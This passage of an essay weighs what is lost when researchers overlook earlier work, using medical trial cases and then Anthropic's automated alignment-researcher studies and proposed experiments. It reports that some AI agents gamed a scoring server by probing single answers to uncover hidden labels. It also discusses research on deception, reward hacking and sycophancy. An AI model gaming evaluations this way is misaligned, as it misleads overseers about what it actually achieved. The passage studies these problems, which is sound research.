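Both large trials had started before the ISAM team published, so by the third standard neither team ignored conclusive evidence when it started its trial. Boesen and Gluud also argue that nobody should have pooled the older trials, because some compared streptokinase with heparin, a drug that also acts on clotting, while others used a placebo, glucose or nothing, and some counted deaths after three weeks and others after six months. They conclude that the large trials were not wasteful. Their paper is a preprint with no protocol registered in advance, and they concede that different choices could have given different answers. But their analysis makes the 1973 date look too early, and most of the supposed waste depends on that date.

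People can stop testing a treatment too soon. By 1990, seven small trials had suggested that magnesium substantially reduced deaths after a heart attack, and in 1993 a group of researchers recommended it for immediate use. Two years later a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. Correcting for repeated testing sets a stricter standard of evidence, but it would not have reliably prevented the mistake. Ten of the earlier trials pooled together fell short of that standard, but all 15 together met it.

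Despite such reversals, streptokinase is not an isolated case. *Accumulating Research*, a survey of cumulative meta-analyses across medicine, includes many in which the answer stayed the same and reviewing the existing trials would have reduced doctors' uncertainty earlier.

### Aprotinin and the outcome that mattered later

Aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In *Randomized controlled trials of aprotinin in cardiac surgery* (2005), Dean Fergusson and colleagues found 64 trials from 1987 to 2002 that recorded whether patients needed a blood transfusion. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the combined odds ratio for needing a transfusion had settled at 0.25. If 60% of patients need a transfusion without the drug, this means 27% need one with it. Other teams then published 52 more trials. The median report cited 20% of the earlier trials, and only 7 of 44 later reports cited the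 largest one, which had 28 times as many patients as the median trial.

The aprotinin trials are a clearer case of waste than the streptokinase trials, because the effect was much larger and the researchers' reference lists show what they failed to cite. But the trials had settled only whether aprotinin reduced transfusions. In 2006 two observational studies linked the drug to kidney damage, and one also linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Fergusson was already leading a trial, BART, that compared aprotinin with two alternative drugs in about 2,300 patients. About 6% of the aprotinin group died within 30 days, compared with about 4% of each of the other groups. The investigators stopped the trial early, and the manufacturer suspended sales worldwide in late 2007.

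Hardly any of the earlier trials could have detected this difference. A trial with 64 patients has 32 in each group, so death rates of 4% and 6% would mean about one death in one group and two in the other. A trial would need about 1,860 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling the small trials would have helped somewhat, but most of them compared aprotinin with a placebo rather than with the other drugs a surgeon might use.

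Researchers still disagree about how dangerous aprotinin is, and *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery* reports that the argument about its withdrawal continues. *Pharmacological management of perioperative bleeding in cardiac surgery* lists seven safety studies published between 2006 and 2013. Four found more deaths with aprotinin and three found no significant difference. On kidney failure, three results were against the drug, one was in its favour and three were inconclusive. *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* found signs of extra deaths among lower-risk patients but not high-risk ones. In 2012 the European regulator decided that the benefits outweighed the risks for bypass operations without other heart surgery.

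A surgeon planning the thirteenth trial in 1992 could therefore have concluded from the first twelve that another small trial measuring transfusions was pointless, but that a large trial counting deaths was worth running. Reading the literature would have changed what the surgeon measured, and that change might have been worth more than preventing unnecessary trials.

### How many earlier trials researchers cite

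The aprotinin researchers were no more careless than usual. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) covered 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis combined at least four trials on one question, which showed what a later trial could have cited. The study counted only earlier trials that were more than a year older than the later one, to give researchers time to find them. The median report cited 21% of these earlier trials.

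Of the 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, however many earlier trials existed, so the share an author cites falls as a field grows, from 40% of five trials to 10% of twenty. The cited trials contained only 24% of the earlier patients, so authors were not picking out the most informative ones.

A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody read the trial. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors left trials out, and some authors may have used the uncited trials when designing their own. An author might also cite one review in place of twelve trials. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, the share of trial reports citing an earlier systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onwards. A review reduces the work of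 reading, because somebody else has already done the searching.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Repeated trials waste effort on a question that somebody has already asked. The loss is harder to count when nobody looks for a remedy because half of the evidence for it is in one field and half in another. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described such a case in 1986.

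In people with Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels in the fingers sometimes tighten and cut off the flow of blood, usually in the cold. Some researchers had linked the condition to thick blood and to platelets that clump easily. Others had found that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson put the findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In an analysis published the following year, he compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on similar changes in blood and Raynaud's, and showed that citations did not connect the two groups.

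In Swanson's reasoning, one literature links A (fish oil) to B (changes in the blood), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and nobody has published the link from A to C. He found the first example by accident, then developed it into a method. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that takes two topics and lists the terms their literatures share.

The method depends heavily on choosing the right two topics. Swanson had a personal reason to look at Raynaud's syndrome, because he had it himself, according to the blog post *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's and used software to rank everything indirectly connected with it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more sophisticated measure. At an hour per candidate, someone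 working down the first list would need about six months of full-time reading to reach fish oil, and would have no way of knowing that it was the one to test.

The first trial was encouraging. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to fish-oil or olive-oil capsules and exposed their hands to cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease, such as scleroderma, did not benefit. Among the others, cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of 11 patients taking fish oil and 1 of 9 taking olive oil. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but a two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, so chance is a plausible explanation.

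Swanson claimed the trial as support for his method in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) later pooled trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, three of which tested essential fatty acids, a group that includes those in fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any of the supplements, though most of the trials were old and of poor quality. More than twenty years after Swanson's paper, doctors still had no good evidence that the treatment worked. He had shown that a hypothesis worth testing could go unnoticed between two literatures, which is a smaller loss than an overlooked cure.

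### Applying the figures to alignment research

Medical trials are easy to pool because many of them test the same thing. According to Boesen and Gluud, the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome must all be comparable before trials can be pooled. Alignment research comes closest to this when different teams run the same test on different models. One such test measures sycophancy by asking a model "Are you sure?" after it answers. The models correspond to the patients, the training method to the treatment, and the share of correct answers that a model abandons to the outcome. Sorting the published results by date could show when it became clear that ordinary RLHF does not fix sycophancy.

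Even here the comparison is imperfect. Heart attacks changed little between 1973 and 1988, but language models changed greatly between 2022 and 2026. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy grew worse as models became more capable, so a result from an old model may not hold for a new one, and repeating the test isn't wasted effort. Researchers also measure sycophancy in different ways, so pooling their results is as doubtful as pooling trials that counted deaths at different times.

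Repeating work also has different consequences in AI. A redundant trial leaves hundreds or thousands of patients without a useful drug, while running an existing sycophancy test on a finished model takes hours and harms nobody. Repeating a large training run to rediscover a failed method may cost a lot of money. AI therefore has no equivalent to the figure of 34,542 later patients in the streptokinase trials, and nobody could calculate one without knowing how often teams repeat expensive experiments rather than cheap tests.

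Inoculation prompting is a closer parallel to aprotinin. The early experiments measured misbehaviour when developers left out the special instruction. Ten more such experiments would have made developers more confident in the method without revealing the weakness that Dubiński and colleagues found by trying related prompts. A developer who reads that a method works should therefore check which behaviour the researchers measured and under which prompts.

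The 21% citation figure is also easy to misuse. It is a share of earlier trials on exactly the same question as the new one, and most capabilities papers have no comparable list of alignment papers they ought to cite. But the researchers who cited so little were specialists writing about their own subject, with searchable databases of the earlier work. If capabilities researchers also cite few of the relevant alignment papers, the cause might be the same lack of time or habit rather than a particular disregard for alignment.

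Swanson's case fits alignment work better where each field has part of an argument. For instance, developers who keep the best of ten answers may not know that a proof from the theory of quantilizers also applies to their method. It shows that the method does, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the original model, which is useful if that model does little harm.

Most conceptual arguments contain no data to pool. Byrnes claims that every reward function available under Silver and Sutton's proposal has a dangerous loophole. Ten papers restating this claim would not narrow any confidence interval, though a reward function that survived a determined search for loopholes would be evidence against it. There is also no agreed date from which to count, because Byrnes's date of 2011 is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's account. A developer who skips such arguments may lose a great deal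 or nothing, and the medical figures can't be used to estimate which.

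## What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would be to give some researchers the alignment literature, withhold it from others, and compare what they build. Nobody seems to have done this with people. Anthropic has come closest with AI agents. In two 2026 studies, it had them work on alignment problems and compared their results with those of human researchers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

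The first study, from April 2026, is about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem Sutskever's team had worked on at OpenAI, in which a larger model trains on a small model's imperfect labels. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovers,

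(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a dataset where the model must predict which chat answers people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with about 110 for two people working eight-hour days for seven days.

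The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server, so they were partly optimising against the test itself. Some cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on data the agents had not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production software, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

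This result gives some support to people who expect developers to find fixes without reading earlier work. If a computer can score an idea within hours, testing ideas may be quicker than studying what others have tried. But the agents had working code for the published methods, and both the problem and the scoring formula came from a 2023 paper by the OpenAI team. Wen and colleagues list no tool for searching the literature and report no run that withheld the earlier work, so nobody can tell from this study how much that work helped.

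Agents that each started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, did much better than agents that started with none. Without a suggestion, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches. Agents with the same training tend to try the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model. In each attempt, the model was trained for about 30 minutes on one processor, then scored on three to five benchmarks.

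On each benchmark, a method closes some share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

The winning methods closed 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The largest of those models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small. But the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost abilities let these drops through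 because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the six human proposals 20%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the 85% includes only the best of many attempts in each run, while the 20% includes all six human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. If that 20% is a relative difference, the best human proposal must have closed about 68% of the gap, since the agents' winner in the main run closed 82%.

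Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison either, because the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. They also say that choosing the best of roughly 150 noisy results inflates the agents' figure, and that researchers at leading companies might have done better than the people they recruited.

Both the humans and the agents knew the literature. The humans had all published on at least one of the ten failures. Four "librarian" agents wrote a survey of earlier methods before the others began, every agent could search the web, and each proposal had to cite at least five works. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best human idea and the best agent idea for deception were also nearly the same. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer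 a neutral question. Both proposals cite the same earlier papers, so this was hardly independent rediscovery.

In a side experiment on sycophancy, however, Chen and colleagues did take the literature away.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed after 150 attempts |
|---|---|
| Web access, literature survey and one another's results | 23.3% |
| Survey and one another's results, no web access | 29.4% |
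| One another's results only | 20.7% |
| Web access and survey, but not one another's results | 17.1% |

Among the agents with no web access, those with the survey scored almost nine points higher. This would be useful evidence if it held up, but each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that. Among the agents with the survey, those with web access scored six points lower, which is more likely to be chance than a real effect. Claude had also almost certainly learned about many of the relevant papers in training, so even the agents without a survey had some knowledge of the literature.

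### Errors that nobody notices

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that such results will carry over to harder problems. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI-written research will contain mistakes that people are unlikely to catch. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that human judges notice but leaves the rest. Agents may also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

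The errors may also be correlated, because the agents share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models adopt personas, they all fail together. A standard formula shows how much evidence disappears. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, the sources are worth about

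n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten papers are worth 1.8.

Chen and colleagues reply that their experiments use benchmarks to test whether a fix works, so a reviewer's poor judgement can't hide a failure. But the results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When they scored agents on only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. A study that uses agents to measure the value of the literature should therefore score them on tests they have never seen and use models from several developers.

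### Four possible studies

Four studies could show more directly whether unfamiliarity with the alignment literature does harm. People who disagree about this should expect different results from each study.

| Study | If developers miss usable results | If the literature is mostly problem statements | If independent rediscovery is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of disclosed failures | In many cases a usable result existed and the team lacked it | Few cases had a usable result in time | Teams that rediscovered a known failure often learned something new about it |
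| Trial of assigned reading | Readers spot more flaws and build safer systems | Readers name more dangers but build no safer systems | Non-readers spot more of the flaws that no paper describes |
| Contest to predict results | People who know the literature predict alignment results better | They predict no better | They share errors, so a mixed panel does best |
| AI agents with and without the literature | Agents with access get good results sooner | Access makes little difference | Agents without access find good methods that the others miss |

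### An audit of disclosed failures

An audit would use the method of the medical studies, which used publication dates to work out what a research team could have known. The organisers would collect failures that developers have disclosed, such as the ChatGPT update of April 2025, and compile a file on each, ending on the day the developer decided to go ahead. They would add files on releases that went well so that raters could not tell which releases had failed, because people who know the outcome tend to find the warning signs obvious. Raters would skip any case they recognised.

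One rater with a background in alignment and one without would separately score each file on the four conditions for harm. They could settle the first condition from published papers. The second and third require internal documents or interviews, so the companies would have to cooperate. To judge whether a team would have used a result, raters could look at how it treated warnings it did receive. A team that released a model despite bad test results would probably also have ignored a paper.

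Suppose, for illustration, that the audit covers 100 failures and that the chances of meeting the first three conditions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, where each chance assumes the earlier conditions were met. A usable result then existed in time for 30 failures. In 12 of those, the team lacked the result and would not have got it another way, and in 6 of the 12 the team would have used it. Familiarity with the literature would therefore have prevented 6 of the 100 failures.

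In 70 of the other 94 cases, there was nothing usable to read, which would be an argument for more alignment research. In 18, the team had the knowledge, or would have got it anyway, and the failure still happened. In the last 6, the team would have ignored the result, so its members needed a stronger incentive more than a reading list.

The fourth condition compares the loss with the cost of reading. If 2,000 engineers each spent 20 hours on the literature at $100 an hour, the reading would cost $4 million. It would pay for itself if the six failures cost more than about $670,000 each. These figures are also invented. A single catastrophic failure among the six would cost more than the other five combined.

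Even 100 cases would give only a rough answer. If six of them were avoidable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. If two of 30 were avoidable, the range would be about 1% to 22%.

The main risk is that the audit's count would be too low, because well-informed developers probably account for a disproportionate share of disclosed failures. Confidential records from developers with few alignment staff would help, if those developers kept any.

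### A trial of assigned reading

A randomised trial would prevent people who were already worried about AI from distorting the comparison by choosing to read more alignment papers. The organisers would recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment and randomly assign half to read alignment papers for four hours, and the other half to read machine learning papers on other topics for the same time. Everyone would then have four hours to plan the training of a coding agent, including its reward, its data and the tests it must pass before release.

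The instructions would contain flaws for participants to find, such as letting the agent edit its own tests, or using customer ratings both as a reward and as evidence that the agent is ready for release. Graders who didn't know which group a plan came from would count the flaws each participant caught. The organisers could also train small models according to the plans and see how the models behaved, so that a participant who wrote "beware of reward hacking" but changed nothing wouldn't get credit for a fix.

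*Predictive Credit* (2026) tested the value of scientific explanations by giving a forecaster the explanation for an experiment, no explanation, or the explanation for a different experiment. The reading trial could similarly add a third group that studies alignment papers about failures that don't occur in the task, to find out whether the content of the reading matters. If this group did as well as the first group, the papers would merely have made people suspicious, and a one-line warning might work as well.

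The trial would have to be fairly large. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of non-readers spot a given flaw, and that the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

(1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4 and p is their average, 0.3. This comes to about 3.25 / 0.04, or 82 people per group after rounding up. Detecting a rise to only 30% would take 294 per group. A trial as small as Field's reading experiment, with about 22 people per group, would detect the rise from 20% to 40% only about 30% of the time.

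Paying 164 people, in two groups of 82, for eight hours each would cost about $197,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. If one person in ten accepted, as in Field's survey, the organisers would have to invite about 1,640, though payment would presumably raise the acceptance rate.

The greatest danger in this test is that the same people might choose both the papers and the flaws. Researchers who read the papers would then have seen the answers in advance, and would do better than non-readers even if the literature seldom covers the flaws that arise in practice. One team should therefore fix the reading list before a second team draws the flaws from real incidents. Some of those incidents would involve flaws that no paper on the list describes, and these would show whether non-readers notice things that readers miss.

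### A contest to predict unpublished results

If the alignment literature contains real knowledge, people who know it should be better at predicting how alignment experiments turn out. The team that discovered emergent misalignment tried something like this test. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that they did "a little survey" in which people tried to predict the result before they heard it. The respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also mentions the survey and describes the respondents as experts.

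Neither account compares people who knew the alignment literature with people who didn't. Evans adds that he knows of no theory or conceptual argument that predicted the result. If he is right, the literature gave its readers little advantage in predicting it. But one surprising result is a poor test, because most people, by definition, get surprising results wrong.

A proper contest would use experiments chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Half might be about alignment, such as whether a certain prompt reduces sycophancy, and half about capabilities. The contestants would first take a short test on usable alignment results, which would measure their knowledge better than Field's list of terms. They would then give a probability for each outcome, and the organisers would calculate their Brier scores, where lower is better.

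People who know the alignment literature may be better forecasters in general, in which case they would also do better on the questions about capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers where lower is better, that they score 0.20 on alignment against 0.24 for the others, and 0.22 on capabilities against 0.23. Their advantage is 0.04 on alignment and 0.01 on capabilities, so knowing the literature could explain at most about 0.03 of their advantage on alignment.

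The organisers would also have to exclude anyone who had heard the results. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, used only papers published after 31 March 2025 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked specialists to predict the winners of 50 A/B tests and left out anyone who had studied the published collection of cases.

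Such predictions are difficult even for specialists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers judged which idea in each of 45 pairs would work better, across five areas including alignment. A majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while an AI system trained for the task was right 64.4%. If both groups are guessing, they will score about the same whatever they have read. A trial round could show which kinds of question are easy enough to be useful.

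Adding contestants helps less when their answers are correlated. The 15 specialists in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* were right 48.5% of the time, but they largely agreed with one another. Their correlation of 0.54 made them equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent forecasters. Alignment researchers who read the same forums may agree just as much. If so, replacing a few of them with capabilities researchers could improve a panel even if the replacements were individually no more accurate.

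The contest's main weakness is that its result depends on which experiments are chosen. If laboratories submit only their most surprising findings, the literature will look worthless, and if they submit routine ones, its readers will look well informed. The organisers should therefore draw at random from a list of planned experiments. They should also repeat each experiment before using it to score anyone, because first results can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure was largely a side effect of the length of the answers.

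### Agents with and without the literature

The side experiment on sycophancy could serve as a pilot for a larger study in which AI agents replace the human participants. The first improvement would be to repeat it. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, detecting a true difference of nine points with 80% power takes about 20 runs with the literature and 20 without. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so a 48-hour run with five agents would cost at most $960. Forty runs would cost about $38,000, plus training for the small models. That is about a fifth of the cost of the trial with people.

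The study is most likely to mislead if the agents without access remember the literature from their own training, because both groups would then do equally well even if the literature were very useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research that appeared after their training data ended, which would also work here. Inoculation prompting, published in 2025, is a good candidate. The organisers would take a model whose training data stopped in 2024, block its access to the web, and ask it to train another model on useful data that also teach cheating. In half of the runs, they would give it the papers on inoculation prompting.

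The time it took to invent the method, or something equally good, in the runs without the papers would directly measure how much time reading saves. The organisers could also record how many runs in each group revealed that related prompts can bring the bad behaviour back. If this weakness was found more often in the runs without the papers, that would be good evidence for working independently.

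A second comparison by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence on whether published ideas hold agents back. They repeated the search on two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, but accepted only proposals that another model judged surprising given earlier work. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34% of the gap, but the resulting model did worse in an open-ended audit by another AI. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, and the model did much better in the audit. One run per failure is too few to tell whether avoiding the obvious methods helps.

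Agents can also try ideas more easily than people can. A team of agents that can test 150 ideas in two days loses little by missing a paper, whereas a company may train its largest model only once or twice a year. If agents without the literature did just as well as those with it, human developers might still lose a good deal by not reading it. If the agents without it did clearly worse despite all those attempts, developers who get far fewer would probably lose even more.
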